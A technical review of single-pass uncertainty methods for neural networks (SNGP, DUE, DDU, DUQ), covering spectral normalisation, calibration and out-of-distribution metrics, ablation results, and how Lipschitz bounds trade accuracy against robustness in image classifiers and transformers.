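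DDU uses the density to measure how unfamiliar an input is and the entropy of the softmax output to measure how ambiguous it is. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this division on clear and artificially ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took almost any value on clothing. The density from a normalised ResNet-18 separated clothing from digits but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. Users should therefore check the density first and interpret the entropy only for familiar inputs.

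In the same test, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped for LeNet and VGG-16, two networks without normalisation or residual connections. Feature collapse would produce this overlap, but the networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

DDU needs enough examples per class to estimate a covariance matrix. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix for 640 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse. In such cases, one must add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal or use the same matrix for all classes. Storage also grows with the number of classes. Liu and colleagues consider both Gaussian mixtures and variational Gaussian processes too resource-intensive for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet, although Mukhoti and colleagues applied DDU to ImageNet.

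### DUQ and the gradient penalty

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) is older than the other three methods and does not use spectral normalisation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). DUQ learns a centre for each class and scores an input by the RBF similarity between its features and each centre. An input whose features are far from every centre has high uncertainty.

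To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a two-sided penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the gradient's size at an input and a fixed target, so it discourages both very steep and very flat regions. Unlike a cap on layer norms, it needs no residual connections. However, it cannot rule out collapse, and it acts only on inputs that occur in training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that training was sensitive to the penalty's weight, and they chose normalisation for DUE because it was faster and more stable. They also considered reversible networks, which can guarantee both limits but use much more memory.

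Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. With class centres at −2 and 2, an ambiguous input at 0 has a similarity of $e^{-2} = 0.135$ to both. An unfamiliar input at 4 has the same similarity to the nearest centre, so DUQ gives both inputs the same uncertainty. DUQ's loss also treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which rules out regression.

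| Method | Constraint on features | Output layer | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Capped convolutions, residual blocks | Random-feature Gaussian process | Covariance of the output weights |
| DUE | The same, plus limits on batch normalisation | Variational Gaussian process | 3% more time on CIFAR-10 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation, residual blocks | Softmax, plus a normal distribution per class | One pass over the data after training |
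| DUQ | Two-sided gradient penalty | Similarity to class centres | Differentiating through gradients during training |

DDU is the easiest to add to an existing training program because it doesn't change the loss. It also separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. DUE is the more natural choice for regression on large datasets, where SNGP's variance can vanish.

### Uncertainty that a single network misses

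All four methods need only one pass through the network at test time and measure distance in that network's features. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that these methods therefore miss the uncertainty between different solutions. Networks trained from different random starts can fit the same data in different ways. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, one network may learn to recognise the animal and another the grass. The two networks will then classify a cow on a beach differently, but neither network's output layer can show that difference.

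*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier et al., 2021) addresses a different problem, noise in the training labels. ImageNet contains about 100 dog breeds, many of which human labellers struggle to tell apart, so labelling errors are more common between some classes than others. The paper's extension of SNGP, HetSNGP, keeps SNGP's output layer and adds random noise to the scores. A small network uses the features to predict how strong this noise is and how it correlates between classes.

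A complete covariance matrix for this noise would have 477 million entries per image for the 21,843 classes of the full ImageNet, so HetSNGP uses a compressed version. It then averages the predictions over random draws of the scores, which takes only one pass through the main network. Fortuin and colleagues also train several HetSNGP networks and average their predictions to capture disagreement between solutions. The computation needed for training and prediction then grows in proportion to the number of networks.

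## Testing the uncertainty estimates

A model's confidence values should be well calibrated, its uncertainty should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and its confidence should fall with its accuracy as images become blurred or noisy. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single measure is not enough. On image benchmarks, SNGP beats an ordinary network on most measures, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process layer rather than spectral normalisation.

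### Calibration error and log-likelihood

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 65% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Errors within a bin can cancel, for example if the network is overconfident about cats and underconfident about ships.

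A predictor can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its input, so Liu and colleagues prefer strictly proper scoring rules, which are minimised only by the true probabilities. Two such rules are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. With ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts 0.1 for each has an ECE of 0 but an NLL of 2.30. An ordinary network on CIFAR-10 has a higher ECE, 0.028, but a much lower NLL, 0.183.

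NLL depends on both calibration and accuracy, so a lower value does not show which of them improved. Confident mistakes increase it heavily, since giving the correct class a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9. ECE and NLL can rank models differently. On ImageNet, SNGP had a better ECE than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks (0.013 against 0.017), but the ensemble had the better NLL (0.857 against 0.93) because it was more accurate.

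### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers testing OOD detection usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two foreign ones have 0.3 and 0.5, the foreign image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

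AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can be high even when the values themselves are badly wrong. IsoMax+, which compares features with a learned prototype for each class, had the highest AUROC of any single model (0.918) in Liu and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. But its ECE was 0.525, because its confidence was far below its accuracy of 95.6%.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare foreign inputs are. If 1% of inputs are foreign, and a threshold flags 90% of them and 10% of the familiar ones, only about 8% of the flagged inputs are foreign.

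The results also depend on the choice of foreign data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, is a far dataset, and CIFAR-100 is a near one. Near datasets are harder to distinguish from the training data, partly because some of their images, such as the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, resemble a training class. Both datasets need the same preprocessing as the training images, or the test may measure differences in preprocessing.

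Finally, the result depends on how one turns the model's output into an uncertainty. Most of Liu and colleagues' results use the highest softmax probability, which depends only on differences between scores. The Dempster–Shafer score also uses their size:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $s_k$ the score of class $k$. Two-class scores of (5, 1) and (1, −3) both give a softmax confidence of 0.98, but their Dempster–Shafer uncertainties are 0.01 and 0.42. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with this score, compared with 0.960 for SNGP with softmax confidence. A comparison between two methods should therefore use the same score for both, or the best score for each.

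### Separating the two parts of SNGP

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR and of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet: an ordinary network, one with only spectral normalisation, one with only the Gaussian process layer, and SNGP, which has both. The corrupted test sets contain images altered by noise, blur and similar effects. For CIFAR, there are 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The near dataset for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, and vice versa. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

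| Dataset | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.8 | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normalisation only | 96.0 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process only | 95.8 | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 95.7 | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.107 | 0.258 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
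| CIFAR-100 | Normalisation only | 80.5 | 0.111 | 0.268 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian process only | 80.3 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 80.3 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.2 | 0.032 | 0.103 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Normalisation only | 76.4 | 0.079 | 0.074 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Gaussian process only | 76.0 | 0.017 | 0.049 | – | – |
| ImageNet | Both | 76.1 | 0.013 | 0.045 | – | – |

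On both CIFAR datasets, normalisation alone had almost no effect. The Gaussian process layer alone cut the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 0.258 to 0.059, and with normalisation added the ECE was 0.060. Adding normalisation to the Gaussian process layer helped most in distinguishing CIFAR-100 from SVHN images, where it raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.846. If the reported spreads of about 0.02 are standard deviations over the ten runs, this difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.009.

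On ImageNet, normalisation alone more than doubled the ECE on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones. A network that had become less confident overall would show this pattern. With the Gaussian process layer in place, normalisation reduced both figures by 0.004.

The comparison probably overstates the Gaussian process layer's advantage in calibration. Liu and colleagues tuned the kernel amplitude on held-out data, choosing 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100 and 1 for ImageNet. The ordinary network had no such adjustment, and the comparison left out temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number tuned on held-out data. The tuning is less likely to explain the gains in AUROC, because the amplitude generally had little effect on OOD detection.

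Liu and colleagues also combined the versions with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with randomly chosen units switched off, and with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. The table gives the AUROC against SVHN for networks with the Gaussian process layer, first without and then with normalisation.

| Combined with | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
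| Nothing | 0.964 → 0.960 | 0.835 → 0.846 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.960 → 0.953 | 0.825 → 0.840 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.970 → 0.967 | 0.828 → 0.838 |
| AugMix | 0.978 → 0.976 | 0.855 → 0.870 |

Normalisation slightly improved results in every CIFAR-100 comparison and slightly worsened them in every CIFAR-10 comparison. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles do best on calibration and OOD detection when their members have both parts, but the CIFAR-10 figures do not support this. They also suggest that normalisation helps less with AugMix, because AugMix teaches the network which differences between images matter. On CIFAR-100, however, normalisation gained 0.015 with AugMix, at least as much as without it.

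### Larger gains outside images

Normalisation helped more with text and genetic sequences. In the text task, a BERT language model assigned users' requests to 150 services and had to recognise requests that belonged to none of them. In the genetic task, a network learned ten classes of bacteria and had to detect sequences from 60 classes that biologists discovered later.

| Task and measure | Ordinary | Normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both |
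|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Requests, ECE | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| Bacteria, AUROC | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| Bacteria, ECE | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

In the test on requests, spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process layer each made calibration worse when used alone, but improved it when combined. In the test on bacteria, normalisation alone improved AUROC slightly more than the Gaussian process layer alone, but even the combined model detected new bacteria poorly.

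The guarantee for residual blocks cannot explain either result. In BERT, Liu and colleagues normalised only one dense layer near the output, which has no residual connection. They did not normalise the transformer layers because they found that pre-training already made those layers preserve distances well enough. The network for bacteria had one convolution and one dense hidden layer, no residual connections, and a norm bound of 10. Normalisation alone raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%, so ordinary regularisation may account for part of the benefit.

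The earlier test of DDU on digits and clothing does not isolate the effect of normalisation. Doing so would require fitting the class densities to the same residual network trained with and without normalisation. Repeating the comparison without residual connections would show whether normalisation helps only when they are present, as the theory predicts.

### Why the proof does not cover image classifiers

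The proof that residual blocks preserve distances assumes that the network has as many features as input values and that every residual branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Image classifiers usually violate both assumptions.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and the Wide ResNet reduces them to 640 features. At any image, there are therefore at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small change has no first-order effect on the features. This makes the lower limit on feature distance relative to input distance 0, whatever the norm bound.

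For their image models, Liu and colleagues set the norm bound to 6. Each branch of the Wide ResNet has two convolutions, so even if the bound holds exactly, the branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 36 before counting batch normalisation. A block can then multiply a distance by anything from 0 to 37. Across the network's 12 blocks, the upper limit is about $7\times10^{18}$, which is too large to be a useful constraint.

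Liu and colleagues needed such a loose bound because convolutional networks lost accuracy under tighter ones. They suspect that the code controls the true norm of a convolution imprecisely and that batch normalisation and dropout change the scale further.

According to Liu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues conclude in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that, under mild assumptions, convolutional residual networks approximately preserve distances between low-pass versions of the images. These versions keep broad areas of light and colour but remove fine detail.

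Two changes to a 2×2 block of pixels can be the same size but affect the block's average differently. Raising all four values by 0.1 raises the average by 0.1. Raising two diagonally opposite values by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 leaves the average unchanged, although both changes have a Euclidean length of 0.2.

A guarantee of this kind would be more useful for far datasets than for near ones, because house numbers and photographs of animals often differ in overall layout, while two similar animals may differ mainly in detail. The ablation is consistent with this but is only weak evidence for it, because adding normalisation to the Gaussian process layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.001 on near datasets and by between −0.004 and 0.011 on SVHN.

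A loose cap could still help for two reasons. First, a branch with a large Lipschitz constant can cancel differences between inputs but doesn't have to. For example, a branch that multiplies one direction by −3 and maps the rest to zero has a constant of 3, but the block multiplies that direction by −2 and leaves the others unchanged, so it never brings two inputs closer together. Second, according to Liu and colleagues, a cap limits how far training stretches the few directions that separate the classes, so differences in other directions remain detectable at the output layer.

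Neither argument shows that 6 is a good value for OOD detection. Liu and colleagues chose the bound and the kernel amplitude by log-likelihood on held-out data from the training distribution, so they did not select settings for their ability to detect OOD inputs.

### Good detection, poor calibration under shift

Detecting that an image is unusual is easier than predicting whether the classifier will get it wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested both in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (conference version 2022). They group single-pass methods by how these methods prevent feature collapse. SNGP, DUE, DDU and DUQ are designed to preserve distances, while other methods make the features retain information about the input. MIR, for example, trains an extra decoder to reconstruct the image from the features.

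Their tests included SNGP, DDU, DUQ and MIR. They left out DUE because they expected it to add little to the results for SNGP. They compared these methods with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network.

Postels and colleagues tested the methods on image classification and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, under gradually increasing shifts. The classification images had artificial corruptions. The segmentation images were street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with artificial corruptions and scenes from the CARLA driving simulator with more realistic changes. The methods scaled to segmentation and detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under both kinds of shift. The researchers also varied the regularisation strength and found that, for some techniques, it was only weakly related to calibration and OOD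 detection.

Calibration here means how well uncertainty tracks the model's performance, which is not the same as a low ECE. Suppose that blur and noise each move an image's features a distance of 3 from the training data, but the network still classifies 90% of the blurred images correctly and only 40% of the noisy ones. An estimate based only on distance gives both groups the same uncertainty, so a user can use it to detect that both are unusual, but not that predictions on the noisy images are less reliable.

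The first SNGP paper, from 2020, appears to have measured calibration on corrupted images as well as on data from the training source, although Postels and colleagues state that it used only the latter. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the 2020 paper's results for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where SNGP had an ECE of 0.090 and an ordinary network 0.153.

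Liu and colleagues' later results also show that SNGP improves calibration under corruption. This is compatible with the main finding, because SNGP can improve on an ordinary network and still have a large error. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.017 on clean images to 0.099 on corrupted ones. Liu and colleagues recommend ensembles of SNGP networks when resources permit. An ensemble of ten reduced the ECE on corrupted images to 0.042, but an ensemble of ten networks with the Gaussian process layer and no spectral normalisation reached 0.041.

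A test should also report accuracy and calibration separately for each corruption strength. A network may be reliable under light blur but unreliable under heavy noise, and an average over all corruptions would hide where calibration fails.

### Simpler methods and ensembles

Calibration under corruption can be improved without spectral normalisation. Tian and colleagues do this by changing only the output layer and how it uses the length of the feature vector. In an ordinary classifier, a longer feature vector means higher confidence. Training lengthens the feature vectors of all training images to reduce the loss, so their length no longer reflects how difficult an image is.

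Their method adds a learned offset that can absorb this general growth. After training, they adjust the offset on held-out data from the training source and reduce it for short features:

$$\text{length used} = \frac{1}{a}\left(\|z\|_2 + b\left(1-e^{-s\|z\|_2}\right)\right)$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector, $a$ is a learned scale, $b$ is the adjusted offset and $s$ controls how quickly the offset takes effect. With $a = 1$, $b = 10$ and $s = 1$, the method adjusts a feature length of 5 to 14.9 and a length of 0.5 to 4.4. A constant offset would give 15 and 10.5, so the method lowers confidence much more for the short feature.

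On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this method had an ECE of 0.067, against 0.090 for SNGP. On clean images, both had an ECE of 0.018, and SNGP had the lower NLL, 0.138 against 0.148. Tian and colleagues copied SNGP's figures from the 2020 paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Such differences can matter a great deal, since the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images was 72.9% in the 2020 paper and 79.0% in Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper.

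Deep ensembles remain the usual reference. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard, but their qualitative ratings of published work also place DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection, with much less computation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a single SNGP network was better than an ensemble of ten ordinary networks at telling CIFAR-100 from SVHN (0.846 against 0.812). The ensemble was better at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (0.914 against 0.902) and more accurate on all three image datasets.

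SNGP's results also depend on how one converts its uncertain scores into probabilities. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replace the softmax with a separate function for each class, either the sigmoid or the normal distribution function, followed by division by the sum. With the sigmoid, the probability of class $k$ is approximately

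$$p_k \approx \frac{\text{sigmoid}(\tilde s_k)}{\sum_j \text{sigmoid}(\tilde s_j)}$$

where $\tilde s_k$ is the score of class $k$ after SNGP's mean-field correction. For three classes with scores of 4, −4 and −4, the first class has a probability of 0.96 if the variances are 0, and 0.75 if they are 10. The formula needs no random sampling, which becomes more expensive as the number of classes grows. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the approach with SNGP and two other methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and report better uncertainty estimates than from sampling through a softmax. Because the approach leaves the features alone, a gain of this kind is no evidence for spectral normalisation.

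An ordinary network can be hard to beat on some tasks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and three runs per method. The ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, in which the model declines to classify the images it is least certain about. The measure was the area under the curve of accuracy on the remaining images against the share rejected.

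The results differed for far OOD detection, which Hofman and colleagues tested with photographs of textures and of plants and animals from iNaturalist. Deep ensembles and CreRL, a method that predicts a set of probability distributions instead of one, clearly outperformed the ordinary network. Someone who only wants to pass doubtful but familiar images to a human may therefore gain little from a more elaborate method. If inputs unlike the training data are likely, a test of SNGP or DDU should include an ordinary network, an ensemble, and the same method without spectral normalisation.

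## Choosing the bound and its cost in accuracy

A Lipschitz limit could lower accuracy by ruling out accurate classifiers or by making them harder to find in training. In classification, it rules out almost none of them. The drop in accuracy arises in training, and its size depends heavily on the loss function and the amount of data. A limit could also raise accuracy by reducing overfitting. Normalised networks are sometimes more accurate than ordinary ones, but it is not clear that smoothness is the reason.

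### What a Lipschitz limit rules out

Liang and Huang object that a small global Lipschitz constant restricts what a network can express. Their example is the function $1/x$ between 0.5 and 1, whose slope is close to −4 at the left end. The function falls from 2 to 1 over this interval, but a 1-Lipschitz function can fall by at most 0.5, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one end or the other.

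This reduces accuracy in regression, where the output has to match a target value, but a two-class classifier only needs the right sign. Suppose the task is to decide whether $1/x$ is above 1.5. The function $(1/x - 1.5)/4$ never has a slope steeper than 1 on the interval, and it changes sign in the right place, at $x = 2/3$. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy or adversarial examples.

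Rescaling keeps the boundary but can leave much of the permitted slope unused. With one output and two classes, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz function is $|f(x)|$. At $x = 0.6$, the rescaled function certifies a radius of 0.042, although the boundary is 0.067 away. The function $2/3 - x$ certifies the full distance. It is a signed distance function, meaning that its absolute value is the distance to the boundary and its sign gives the class. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a function exists for essentially any two-class boundary. If the boundary is that of the most accurate classifier possible, no other 1-Lipschitz function with the same error has better certificates.

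They also tested how complicated a boundary a constrained network can learn. One network reproduced the outline of the fourth iteration of the Koch snowflake, a fractal. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which it could only do by memorising them. Both networks had orthogonal weight matrices and sorting activations. Anil and colleagues showed that networks with spectral normalisation and ReLU can represent fewer functions, so these results are weaker evidence that those networks can learn such complicated boundaries.

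A decision boundary helps robustness only if it can stay away from the data on both sides. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured how close images from different classes come to each other in ℓ∞ distance.

| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training image | Closest pair, both training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
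| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 examples, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, also had a few such images.

If different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier can resist every perturbation shorter than $r$. For two classes, Yang and colleagues use

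$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{negatives}) - \text{dist}(x, \text{positives})}{2r}$$

At a positive example the second distance is 0 and the first is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1. Moving the input by some distance changes $f$ by at most that distance divided by $r$, so its sign cannot change within distance $r$ of the example. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. Euclidean distances are never smaller than ℓ∞ distances, and they should be much larger for two photographs that differ in thousands of values.

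A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these data at these radii. But computing $f$ requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, and a network has to generalise from a sample. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the most robust training methods also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout narrowed the gap for two of these methods.

### How the loss moves the network between accuracy and robustness

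For labels $y$ of 1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss with temperature $\tau$ is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right)$$

Most software uses $\tau = 1$. Calibration uses the inverse convention, dividing scores by a temperature. An ordinary network that classifies its training data correctly can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero, because the scores of two examples with different labels move further apart while the distance between the examples stays fixed. In their test on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

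A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower the loss in this way. If two examples from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, the best balanced scores are 0.5 and −0.5. With $\tau = 1$ the confidence is then 0.62 and the loss 0.47, however long training continues. With $\tau = 10$ the same scores give a confidence of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007.

The temperature $\tau$ also determines which examples influence training most. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{\tau y f(x)})$. Suppose the network classifies one image correctly with a score of 0.5 and gets another wrong by 0.1. With $\tau = 1$ the factors are 0.38 and 0.52, so enlarging the first image's good margin influences training almost as much as correcting the mistake. With $\tau = 20$ they are 0.00005 and 0.88, so the first image has almost no influence.

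At very low temperatures, the loss becomes linear and training maximises the average of $y f(x)$, which is the average certified radius with wrong predictions counted as negative. This can produce a poor classifier. The appendix of *Pay attention to your loss* gives an example on a line, with points at 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 and so on that alternate between two classes. To maximise the average, the score has to rise by 3 across each long gap, but it can fall by at most 1 across each short one, so it climbs overall along the row. In a long row, no threshold classifies much more than half of the points correctly, although a 1-Lipschitz function can separate the classes perfectly.

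The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, m - y f(x))$, offers the same control through its margin $m$. Once an example's score exceeds $m$, it no longer affects training. A small $m$ therefore favours accuracy and a large $m$ favours robustness. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% clean validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout, though networks tuned for clean accuracy have smaller certified radii. Béthune and colleagues blame the default of $\tau = 1$ for part of the poor accuracy that earlier papers reported.

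Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how much the loss alone can change a network's behaviour. They trained a single 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 and divided its score vector $s$ by $\text{std}(s) + t$ inside the loss, where $\text{std}(s)$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
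| $t = 0$ | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| $t = 0.1$ | 76.8% | 61.7% |

With $t = 0$, the scores always have a spread of 1 inside the loss, so tiny margins are enough. With $t = 0.1$, an original spread of 0.01 becomes only about 0.09 inside the loss, which is too small for a confident prediction. The network then has to produce larger differences between scores by using the slope that the constraint permits. No value of $t$ was good for both kinds of accuracy.

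In a plain ReLU network, the norm bound $c$ has almost the same effect as the temperature, so tuning both is mostly redundant. For example, ten layers of norm 1.5 can compute the same functions as ten layers of norm 1 with all scores multiplied by $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, provided the biases are rescaled to match. In a residual network, $c$ also limits how much each block can change its input, so the two settings are not interchangeable.

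### Network size and the amount of data

A smooth fit may require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The result assumes that the labels contain noise and that the function fits them more closely than the noise level. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out much like points on a high-dimensional sphere and that the parameters are not extremely large. About $n$ parameters can be enough to memorise the data, but memorising them smoothly takes about $nd$.

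For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, so a network with one million parameters would need a constant of about 12. But images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Prach and Lampert estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28 from the rate at which nearest neighbours get closer as the dataset grows, which makes $nd$ only 1.4 million. The law only sets a lower limit on the constant, so it does not guarantee that a larger network will be smooth, and it concerns the fit to training data rather than accuracy on new images.

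Prach and Lampert tested whether capacity limits the performance of 1-Lipschitz networks. A fully connected network trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, so it was large enough to fit them robustly. But it generalised poorly, with much worse test results at every radius. Larger networks have since raised the records for certified accuracy, so capacity still matters, especially with extra data.

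They explain the failure with a constructed task. Each input has $d-1$ features equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One more feature gives the label directly but has a tiny magnitude. An ordinary classifier can use this feature to label every input correctly, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule. With $d = 23$, there are 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, no method can do better than guessing on average.

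CIFAR-10 seems to have some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most to least variation.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
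| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy using them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy on those components was no better than chance, even on its training images. Some patterns that improve accuracy can therefore be too faint for a robust classifier to use.

More data reliably raised certified accuracy. Doubling the number of training images added about 5 points at equal compute, while more compute with the same images helped much less. The gains cannot continue at this rate, since accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%. When the gap between training and test certificates is large, adding data or augmentation is therefore a better first step than loosening the bound.

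### Transformers with enforced bounds

The cost is much higher in language models. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weight norms of a transformer with 145 million parameters throughout training. Since ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, they also changed the architecture. They removed layer normalisation, limited the size of the token vectors entering the network, and divided the attention products by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. With $N$ layers, each residual connection became

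$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x)$$

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. An ordinary residual connection would have a limit of 2.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next token of internet text. Norms are rescaled so that a spectral norm of $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$ equals 1. The Lipschitz bound refers to the largest root-mean-square change in any token. The hard and soft caps approximate clipping.

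| Constraint and maximum norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap, 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap, 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Normalisation, 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Normalisation, 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Ordinary model | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

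The constrained model matched the ordinary one only with four times as many training tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything. Bounds become this large because factors even slightly above 1 multiply across layers. Two matrices of norm 8 give a feedforward block a constant of about 57, after allowing for the activation. With ten blocks, the modified residual connection reduces each factor to 6.6, but their product is still about 150 million. Attention layers add further factors that grow with the size of the activations.

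The true constants are probably far smaller, as the modest activations suggest. The constrained models also trained without diverging, whereas the modified model without weight limits diverged. On a much easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time, a three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned.

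The optimiser also affects how small a bound a network can have at a given accuracy. Muon makes weight updates whose spectral norm is known in advance, so the constraint can counteract each update exactly. Across 2,400 small training runs, Muon reached lower loss at a given Lipschitz bound than the more common AdamW. Of two fully connected networks with about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the one trained with Muon and a soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8.

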